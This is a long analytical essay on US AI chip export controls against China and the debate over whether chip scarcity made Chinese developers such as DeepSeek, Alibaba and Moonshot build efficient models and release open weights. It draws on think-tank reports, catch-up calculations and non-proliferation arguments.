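# Chip scarcity and China's efficient open-weight AI models

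## The chip controls, the Chinese developers and the questions in dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the equipment that makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issues these chip controls. Chinese companies have kept building large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Several, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have become known for building models that need comparatively little computing power and for letting anyone download them. According to a common account, which may be only partly right, the controls led to both practices. In this account, companies short of chips learned to do more with less computing power, then gave their models away, putting advanced AI within reach of people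 the controls should have kept from it.

### Chips and compute

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. To run one, a computer mostly multiplies big tables of numbers (matrices). Many of the multiplications are independent, so a chip can do many at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games, already worked this way. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, adapted GPUs to AI. In 2017 the company added circuits that each carry out 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one tick of the chip's clock.

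Besides doing arithmetic, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, which must constantly exchange partial results over fast links. A chip designer can reduce the speed of the arithmetic, the memory or the links without changing the other two, and Nvidia did this for its Chinese customers.

AI developers use compute, or processing power, in three ways. Researchers first test designs and training data on smaller models, and discard most of the results. The final training run then produces the model that the company releases, and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. After that, the company needs compute for inference, which means running the finished model for users, and it needs more as users are added and answers get longer. The training costs that companies publish usually cover only the final run, so comparing such a figure with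 a rival's whole budget can make a company's spending look far lower than it is. A chip shortage can also limit one use of compute but not another. For example, a company may have enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve it to millions of people.

### What the rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or goods for use in a Chinese supercomputer. To limit what China could make as well as what it could buy, BIS also required a licence to supply factories in China that made advanced chips, and would by default refuse one if the factory was Chinese-owned. Logic chips, which do calculations, counted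 as advanced if they were made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometres or below.

For the AI chips themselves the rule had two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was the speed of its links to other chips, 600 gigabytes per second. The other was a score for arithmetic, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

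TPP = 2 × MAC × b

Here MAC is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The threshold was 4,800, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers just reaches it (300 × 16). Nvidia's leading AI chips of the time, the A100 and the H100, were over both thresholds.

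Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two numbers, so it slowed the links and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and the H800. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), puts the links of both chips at 400 gigabytes per second. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives 300 for the H800 in *Where the Chips Fall*. The H800 also lost high-precision arithmetic, which matters much less for AI than for scientific simulation. Otherwise, both chips were nearly identical to the ones BIS had restricted.

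A year later BIS removed link speed from the test. The rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) require a licence for any chip that passes either the arithmetic threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The density test catches small, powerful chips that a buyer could wire together in larger numbers. Under the rules as of January 2025, a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 fell under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which closed the route through foreign subsidiaries.

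These changes took effect on 16 November 2023. By then the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia against designing another chip around a threshold: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Nvidia designed around the new thresholds too. The H20, which it announced that November, is an H100 with fewer working cores, so it does arithmetic much more slowly, but its memory is fast. This makes it better suited to inference, in which a chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory, than to training. Chinese companies that bought chips legally were therefore limited first by the slow links between H800s, which did AI arithmetic at nearly full speed, and later by the H20's slow arithmetic.

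The US government has since blocked the H20, allowed it again and, in December 2025, agreed to sales of the stronger H200. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) covers the H200 decision. The controls never cut China off completely. Chinese companies could still use GPUs in data centres abroad, and Huawei, the maker of China's best domestic AI chips, bought more than two million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) through shell companies. IFP describes these purchases as a direct violation of the controls.

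### Open weights, open source and distillation

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, place AI models on a scale of openness. Near one end are closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series, which users can reach only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Many people reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, which few do, but newspapers often call the Chinese models open source. DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, while its R1 of January 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3 have standard software licences (MIT and Apache 2.0) that allow nearly anything.

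Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies on other people's computers or see how people use them. Those people can also train the model further, including to remove its refusals.

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single GPU. The model uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some of the parameters, in this case 95 billion, or about 4 per cent. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need a different part of the model.

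Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies do this with their own models, to make small versions of large ones, but they can also do it with a competitor's. This spares the developer some of the experiments and compute that went into the competitor's model, so a low training cost may be partly due to work done on the competitor's chips, as well as to the developer's own ingenuity.

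### The developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong open-weight models, and the argument about chips mostly concerns five of them.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was first funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, triggered a 17 per cent fall in Nvidia's share price on 27 January 2025. The company took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised over $7 billion with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as its top backers, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang kept control by leading the round, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. State-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind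 DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Registration records list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the backers of its Series B round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, funds its Qwen team itself. Qwen models come in many sizes, and for years developers could download most of them. Alibaba released its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 with closed weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In results Alibaba announced, the model outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

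Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, on the strength of Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July. (The headline of ChinaTechNews.com (2026), *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.) Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, publishes the GLM models, and MiniMax, in Shanghai, announced another model for open release in August 2026. Both started on venture capital and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

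A chip shortage does not affect these companies equally. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai face tighter limits on compute and focus on one flagship model at a time, while Alibaba can draw on its own cloud business to maintain a whole family of models.

### Five claims that people run together

Soon after R1 appeared, Yasir Atalan argued in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that Chinese laboratories were finding new efficiencies despite their limited access to American chips. Atalan went on to praise R1's open licence, to say that the gap between the two countries was narrower than people had assumed, and to call for a rethink of the controls. Much of the later debate has moved along the same track, and it contains at least five claims:

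1. The shortage of chips made Chinese developers train more efficiently.
2. The shortage made them publish their weights.
3. The published models are near the frontier, that is, close to the best models that any company has released.
4. The published models have spread widely around the world.
5. Their spread defeats a purpose of the chip controls.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Developers also have reasons to be efficient without the controls, since using less compute saves money, and the French company Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model before DeepSeek made the design famous. The chips behind V3 and R1 were mostly H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally, according to IFP, so it is unclear how much the controls had limited DeepSeek by then. Slow links between chips were one limit, and Del Sozzo and colleagues point to reports that DeepSeek's engineers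 found ways to compensate for them. A technical choice that would make little sense on an unrestricted chip is good evidence that the controls shaped the model. Statistical comparisons with developers who had plenty of chips, and records of what changed when the chip supply changed, can show whether Chinese efficiency went beyond the general trend. It also matters which chips a company really had. A White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and if that is true, K3 is weak evidence of what developers can do when chips are scarce.

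A company can build efficient models without publishing their weights, so the claim that chip scarcity encourages publication needs its own evidence. The link is plausible, because a company without enough chips to serve users worldwide may prefer to let others run its models. But Meinhardt and colleagues list several other motives, including standing with researchers abroad, a community of outside developers who improve the models, and pressure from rivals who publish. They also give government support a substantial role. The companies' stated reasons and the record of who published what and when are both relevant. Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max is difficult to reconcile with the view that chip controls lead directly to open weights, though Alibaba is also better supplied with chips than most developers.

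Testing is the way to judge how good the models are, regardless of why developers released them. In December 2025 the best Chinese models shared first place with American ones on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report the ranking, warn that developers can game such sites and that a company's own scores often differ from those of independent testers. Results from government and independent testers therefore deserve more weight.

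Spread is harder to measure, because anyone can copy an open-weight model and nobody can count the copies. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. Those figures do not separate a small model that runs on a laptop from one that needs a rack of GPUs. A company could publish a frontier model that hardly anyone has the hardware to run, while its weaker models spread widely.

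Whether any of this defeats the controls depends on what they are for. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's weapons, its military decision-making and its human rights abuses. The Congressional Research Service adds the aim of keeping an American lead in chips and AI. Non-proliferation is a separate aim, which is to keep dangerous AI in few hands by limiting chips, and published weights threaten it most directly. They do little to ease China's chip shortage, which CSIS's Atalan expected to keep limiting how many users Chinese companies could serve. Non-proliferation may fail even if a model does not spread widely, because one copy in the wrong hands is enough if the model can help someone do serious harm. Even a hundred million downloads would not be a failure if the model lacked that ability. The relevant evidence is therefore tests of dangerous abilities and records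 of misuse, along with a necessarily rough estimate of how strong the Chinese models would be if Nvidia had been free to sell China everything it makes.

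## The theory: scarcity as a spur to efficiency and chip limits as a brake on proliferation

The claim that a chip shortage made Chinese developers more efficient applies an old idea in economics. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks wrote that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, firms have a reason to invent ways of using less of it. If wages rise faster than the price of machinery, for example, firms can profit by inventing machines that replace workers. Economists call this induced innovation. An AI developer's main inputs are compute, data and skilled staff, and the chip controls made only compute more expensive. Chinese companies could still get it, but they had to use slower chips, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

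When compute becomes more expensive, a company can adopt a technique that others have published but that was hardly worth the trouble while chips were plentiful, or it can invent a new one. The two responses look much the same from outside. Adopting a known technique, as DeepSeek did with the mixture-of-experts design, makes a company's models cheaper. Only a new technique adds to what the field knows, and it could in principle put the company ahead of rivals with more chips.

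Hicks's theory has a well-known weakness. The economist Wilfred Salter pointed out in 1960 that a firm wants to cut its total costs, so it will welcome a saving on any input, expensive or cheap. American AI companies would also like to spend less on compute, and because they buy so much of it, they have more to gain. A method that cuts compute by 10 per cent is worth $100 million to a company that spends $1 billion on chips, and $5 million to one that spends $50 million. Daron Acemoglu's later models of innovation include both an incentive to save the scarce input and an incentive to make better use of the plentiful one. Theory alone does not show which is stronger for AI chips.

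### The argument over DeepSeek

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a think tank commentary published two days after Nvidia's share price crashed, argues that companies with extraordinary amounts of compute feel less pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by adding more of the best chips, so they worked on cheaper ways to train. The controls may therefore be speeding up China's progress in AI. Brookings also warns that once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both plenty of compute and the efficient methods it learned while compute was scarce.

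The commentary makes this claim conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being right. It also generalizes from one company and cannot show what the same engineers would have done with unlimited H100s.

A week later, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim took the other side in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They note that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months over the previous twelve years. That is eighteen halvings, or a roughly 262,000-fold reduction, and most of it came before anyone restricted China's access to chips. American companies also try to get more out of a fixed budget, for example by building small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cheap Chinese model may therefore just be following the existing trend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, made a similar point that January. Willison's *On DeepSeek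 and Export Controls* (2025) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay of the same name, in which he says that the whole field is constantly finding ideas that make models more efficient.

Lin and Heim's second point is about experiments. They compare training a model to chemistry, in which a researcher tries many mixtures and throws most of them away. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 left out what Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the science committee of the House of Representatives, put at hundreds of earlier experiments. A developer short of chips can try fewer mixtures, so scarcity may give it a stronger motive to find efficient methods and a weaker ability to find them. (How much compute it takes to invent an algorithm is something that researchers have tried to measure.)

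They also argue that if less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with hardly any would lead the field, instead of companies that have spent over $500 million on AI chips. This is a good argument against the view that scarcity always helps, but it provides little evidence about the effect of chips alone, because a poor start-up usually lacks money, data and experienced staff too. Induced innovation is also a theory about where a firm directs its effort. A company could get more out of each chip because it has few of them, and still build worse models than it would have built with more.

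Brookings' claim that the controls may accelerate China's progress is much stronger than the claim that they encourage efficiency. If the controls cut a developer's compute to a tenth, the developer progresses faster only if scarcity leads it to methods more than ten times as efficient as those it would otherwise have used. Scarcity seems most likely to help a company that has enough chips to experiment but not enough to waste. DeepSeek may have been such a company. According to RAND, it had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s from before the controls, and then trained V3 on H800s. If BIS had restricted the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which do arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also attributes part of DeepSeek's success to failures in how the US government first applied the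 controls.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Efficient methods rarely stay with the company that found them. DeepSeek published many of its own, and American companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could use them too. To work out who gains when everyone becomes more efficient, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model. They adapted it from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had asked the same question about training data. In slightly simplified notation,

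p = A(H(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. H turns money into operations, and depends on the quality and price of the chips. A turns operations into p, the performance of the finished model, and depends on the algorithms. Both H and A improve over time, which has two consequences.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more people can afford to train such a model. Training a program to label a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance achievable on a given budget also rises. This is the performance effect, and it benefits rich developers as well as poor ones.

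Pilz and colleagues imagine an ability, Capability X, that appears in any AI model above a certain level of performance. At first nobody can train such a model. As efficiency improves, the biggest spender becomes able to, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By then, in their account, the biggest spender has developed abilities that nobody else has, so small developers eventually match the leader's past abilities but remain behind it.

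In practice, some conditions narrow the lead. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for reading handwritten digits, the leader stops improving once it reaches that ceiling, and everyone else catches up later. The lead widens when leaders increase their spending faster than their followers and keep some of their best algorithms secret, as they tend to do.

The model also treats an efficiency improvement as equally available to everyone, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more the more compute a developer has. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research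 group Epoch AI, reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many operations. If large models follow the same pattern, a company with few chips gets less out of the same idea than a company with many. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the estimates for frontier models extend the trend by a factor of 100,000, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic.

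### How long a tenfold shortage lasts

The access effect makes it possible to estimate how long a chip shortage should hold a developer back. Suppose that two companies know the same methods, but one has only a tenth of the other's compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the smaller company can match the larger one's present model after

t = log G ÷ log r

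years, where G is the gap in compute, in this case 10. A much-quoted estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, puts r at about 3. The answer is then 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same sum in chips: if training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, training its equal two years later would take about 1,000.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the figure was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now thinks it is around 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, groups models by capability level and tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach each level. The compute needed falls 60-fold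 a year, averaged across levels.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months |

So a tenfold shortage could hold a company back for more than three years or for little more than half a year. The range is wide partly because the estimates do not all measure the same thing. A company that is catching up can train on a stronger model's output, as in distillation, but the leading company has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. Estimates that include such models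 will show faster progress than the leading company could achieve on its own.

The smaller company would also still be well behind the frontier when it matched today's in 2.1 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute developers use for notable models. If the larger company kept up that rate and the smaller one got no new chips, the tenfold gap in compute would grow to about 190-fold over those 2.1 years.

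A smaller company may catch up much sooner than the formula predicts. DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months, and with less compute. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, it falls by a factor of only 1.7 over a six-month lag, which leaves a factor of 5.8 of a tenfold gap unexplained. At Epoch AI's rate of 10-fold a year, the unexplained factor is 3.2.

Induced innovation could explain the difference if the company with fewer chips were three to six times as efficient as the frontier developer had been, but there are more mundane explanations. The gap in compute may never have been tenfold, because the company had legal H800s, smuggled chips or rented ones, or because its American rival divided its own chips among many projects and millions of users. The company may have distilled the rival's model, or avoided many failed experiments because it knew that a certain kind of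 model would work. Its test scores may overstate its model's ability, since developers can train towards well-known benchmarks. And the rival may have finished its model months before releasing it, in which case the true lag is longer than the public one. The theory that scarcity spurs efficiency predicts a short lag, but a short lag on its own is weak evidence for the theory.

It is more worrying for people who count on chip limits to keep AI from spreading, because the cause of a short lag hardly matters to them.

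### The case for chip limits as non-proliferation

Advocates of using chip limits to slow AI proliferation borrow much of their language from nuclear arms control. The researcher Haydn Belfield called the controls of 2022 and 2023 "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips (quoted in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). He proposes following them with a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's AI chief.

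Their argument begins with the importance of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that very few factories can make, so governments can count them and block their sale. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs in one place, while the finished model can run on only a few. It is therefore far easier to limit who trains a dangerous model than who runs one. If only a handful of organisations can train such models, governments can monitor them, test their models and keep the most dangerous ones from spreading. The access effect will eventually allow other developers to train equally capable models, but the rest of the world will have had time to prepare.

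The argument does not require chip limits to be perfect, but it assumes that an organisation able to train a dangerous model will not publicly release the model's weights.

People who make the argument also have different aims, which a single open release affects very differently.

Amodei wants export controls to slow a rival state. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* reproduces passages in which he says their purpose is to keep democratic nations at the front of AI development. Amodei writes that it will take millions of chips to make AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his conclusion that if China cannot get those chips, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, "at least temporarily".

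Barnett, who works at MIRI, mainly wants to limit who can train frontier models anywhere in the world. Governments would ban training above a certain amount of compute and gather the world's AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. This arrangement would need China as a participant rather than a target.

Hendrycks and colleagues put most weight on a third aim, keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. They think no country should try to be the only one with powerful AI, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They see chip limits as a way to stop people whom threats cannot deter. They would even like China to guard its own chips more carefully, and they compare this to the United States paying to secure Russian uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

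If a Chinese company trained a model that could give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, and published the weights, the third aim would fail immediately and permanently. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing the same weights, because terrorists are much more likely than a government to use them to make such a weapon. An attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and hardware to run the model, but would no longer need 10,000 GPUs or anyone's permission.

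Chip limits can still mostly restrict who trains frontier models, even when model weights are released openly. Someone who downloads the weights can adapt or distil them, but cannot train a better model from scratch. The exception is a model good enough at AI research to find more efficient ways of training. Barnett counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could not hurt anyone directly.

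The setback to Amodei's aim came when the company managed to train the model, before the release. Publishing the model gives China nothing new and lets American companies study it too. An American company that published its best weights would set back this aim much more. A country also needs chips to run many copies of a model. The LessWrong post objected that China could steal the first superhuman models, and the reply was that China might lack the compute to compete with them.

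That reply applies to smaller groups too. Reasoning models get better answers by computing for longer, so the same weights may be more capable on a thousand GPUs than on eight. Barnett allows that if a model becomes dangerous only after a lot of inference, it may be dangerous only on large clusters, which governments can find. Chip limits would then still partly limit how people use a published model. But Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the same trend weakens much AI regulation, which targets large training runs and will miss models that owe their abilities to something else.

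Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect chip limits to work alone, so they also want AI companies to protect their model weights from theft and governments to agree never to allow the release of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. No such agreement exists, and the chip controls don't stop a company from publishing models it has trained.

### The AI Diffusion Framework and its gap

The US government once wrote an export rule for model weights as well as chips, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as the first rule to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. It covered those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For chips, the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close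 allies had privileged access, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries were each limited to 50,000 advanced GPUs a year, according to Caputo, unless the buyers met demanding security requirements.

The framework exempted open-weight models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them, partly because US export rules generally don't cover anything that is already public. Requiring a licence to send China a file that anyone there can download would also achieve little. In the text of the rule, BIS also reasoned that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that for the time being the benefits of letting developers publish outweighed the dangers.

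These controls make sense as a way to stop a rival state from obtaining American secrets, but they are an odd way to prevent proliferation, because a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could give them to everybody without one. The judgement about risk also depended on open-weight models staying well behind, but DeepSeek released R1 in the same month. Even a rule that covered open weights would have done little in practice to stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing its own work.

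The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The older controls on selling chips to China did not depend on it and stayed in force.

The government kept its legal power over models and used it in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign users of the more widely used model did not get it back until 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as proof that a government can withdraw a closed model within days. It could not do this with Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released later in July. They compare open weights to the encryption software of the 1990s, which the United States tried to keep from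 foreigners until it had spread so widely that there was little point in trying.

### Would more chips mean stronger open weights?

There are two main replies to the argument that published weights make chip controls useless for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands.

The performance effect means that a developer with more compute and the same methods trains a better model. A company that publishes good weights on a tenth of the frontier's compute might publish frontier weights if it had the rest. On the 3-fold estimate, lifting the controls would bring the release of a given capability forward by 2.1 years. The models that Chinese companies have published should therefore be compared with those they would have published if they could have bought every chip they wanted, which might well have been more dangerous.

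The weak point of this reply is that it assumes the companies would still have published. If they publish partly because chips are scarce, a company with plenty might keep its best model closed, as the better-supplied Alibaba has done with its newest flagship. More chips would then mean a stronger model, but fewer people would have its weights. People who say that the controls cause open release therefore cannot assume that lifting them would put stronger weights into circulation. The controls' defenders cannot assume this either, unless they think that Chinese companies publish mainly for other reasons.

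### How much time a delay gives defenders

The other reply is that dangerous capabilities will spread, but the time before they do is valuable. Pilz and colleagues call this time the critical period. It starts when a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability and ends when the capability reaches people who would misuse it. During it, the developer can tell governments what it has found and use its stronger model for defence, for example to find flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Governments can restrict laboratory equipment or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the critical period for that model's capabilities is over.

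The time is more useful against some dangers than others. Software makers can fix a flaw and distribute the fix, and AI may give them a large lead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that an early version of its strongest model, working by itself, found serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers. But they also warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than many organisations can fix them. Biology looks worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model may fail to find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. Developers may also be slow to notice what their models can do, which would leave less time to prepare defences.

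The formula for catching up also gives a rough estimate of the delay the controls add. Suppose they cut a developer's compute to a third of what it would have had. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the developer is delayed by a year. At 10-fold the delay is under six months, and at MIRI's 60-fold it is about three months. These figures leave out distillation from American models, which could shorten the delay further, and any efficiency gains induced by the shortage itself. They also apply only to developers the controls affect. Meta, which could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. If any company in its position releases a dangerous model, the critical period ends for everyone, however few chips China has.

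## What the Chinese developers say about chips and openness

Chinese developers' public statements give some support to the claim that chip scarcity made their companies more efficient, but hardly any to the claim that it made them publish their weights. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has spoken at length at least three times since 2023, and researchers from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent spoke at a conference in January 2026. Whether scarcity changed how these companies work is partly a question of motives, which founders and research leaders know better than outsiders do. But they are also speaking to recruits, investors and two governments, which may influence what they say.

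### Who was speaking, and to whom

Liang gave the first interview in May 2023, seven months after the first chip controls, when DeepSeek was a new company looking for staff. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) calls it his first public interview in more than ten years in business. The same journalist, Yu Lili of the Chinese business publication Waves, interviewed him again in July 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. An English translation appears in *Deepseek*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Liang also used both interviews to attract recruits, praising young graduates of Chinese universities and describing a workplace with hardly any hierarchy.

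Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted the conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, shortly after Z.ai had gone public. A Chinese technology blogger posted a transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) contains about half of it in English. The speakers were addressing rivals and fellow researchers, who would have noticed an obvious exaggeration.

Liang made his third long statement privately, in a four-hour online meeting in mid-May 2026 for the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. According to ChainCatcher, DeepSeek had mostly settled on its investors by then, so Liang had less need to pitch the company than a founder usually does. In July a transcript of about 34,000 Chinese characters spread online.

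The transcript is probably genuine. In *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026) of China's *National Business Daily* report that institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told them it was authentic. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported one of its main points in May, two months before the leak. Liang also suspended the next funding round, partly out of frustration at the online reports of his remarks, according to sources cited by Fortune (2026), which suggests the remarks were his. However, Fortune noted that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and The Low Down (2026), which translated the questions and answers, warns that Liang has not confirmed it. Individual figures may also be wrong, since someone had to turn four hours of speech into text.

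None of these speakers faced the legal liability that a company takes on in a stock market listing prospectus. Their remarks deserve the most weight when they were awkward for the speaker or when the speaker repeated them to different audiences.

### How short of chips they say they are

DeepSeek began with more chips than most Chinese companies. Yu cites a Chinese report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and High-Flyer, with its A100s, was one of them. Even so, Liang said in 2023 that researchers always want more compute, because every successful small experiment makes them want to run a larger one.

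By July 2024 Liang was blaming the controls directly. Asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he replied that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is the plainest statement by any of the founders that the controls hurt. Later in the interview, though, he said anyone at DeepSeek could use the chips in the training cluster at any time without approval. A company desperately short of chips would probably ration them more strictly.

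At the Beijing conference, Junyang Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He was more worried about how each side used its compute than about the gap. OpenAI and its American rivals put a great deal of it into research on the next generation of models, he said, while Qwen used the vast majority of its own to meet delivery commitments. This matters for the theory that scarcity encourages innovation, because research is the work a company can most easily postpone when customers are waiting. The complaint is also striking because Alibaba is one of the better-supplied companies.

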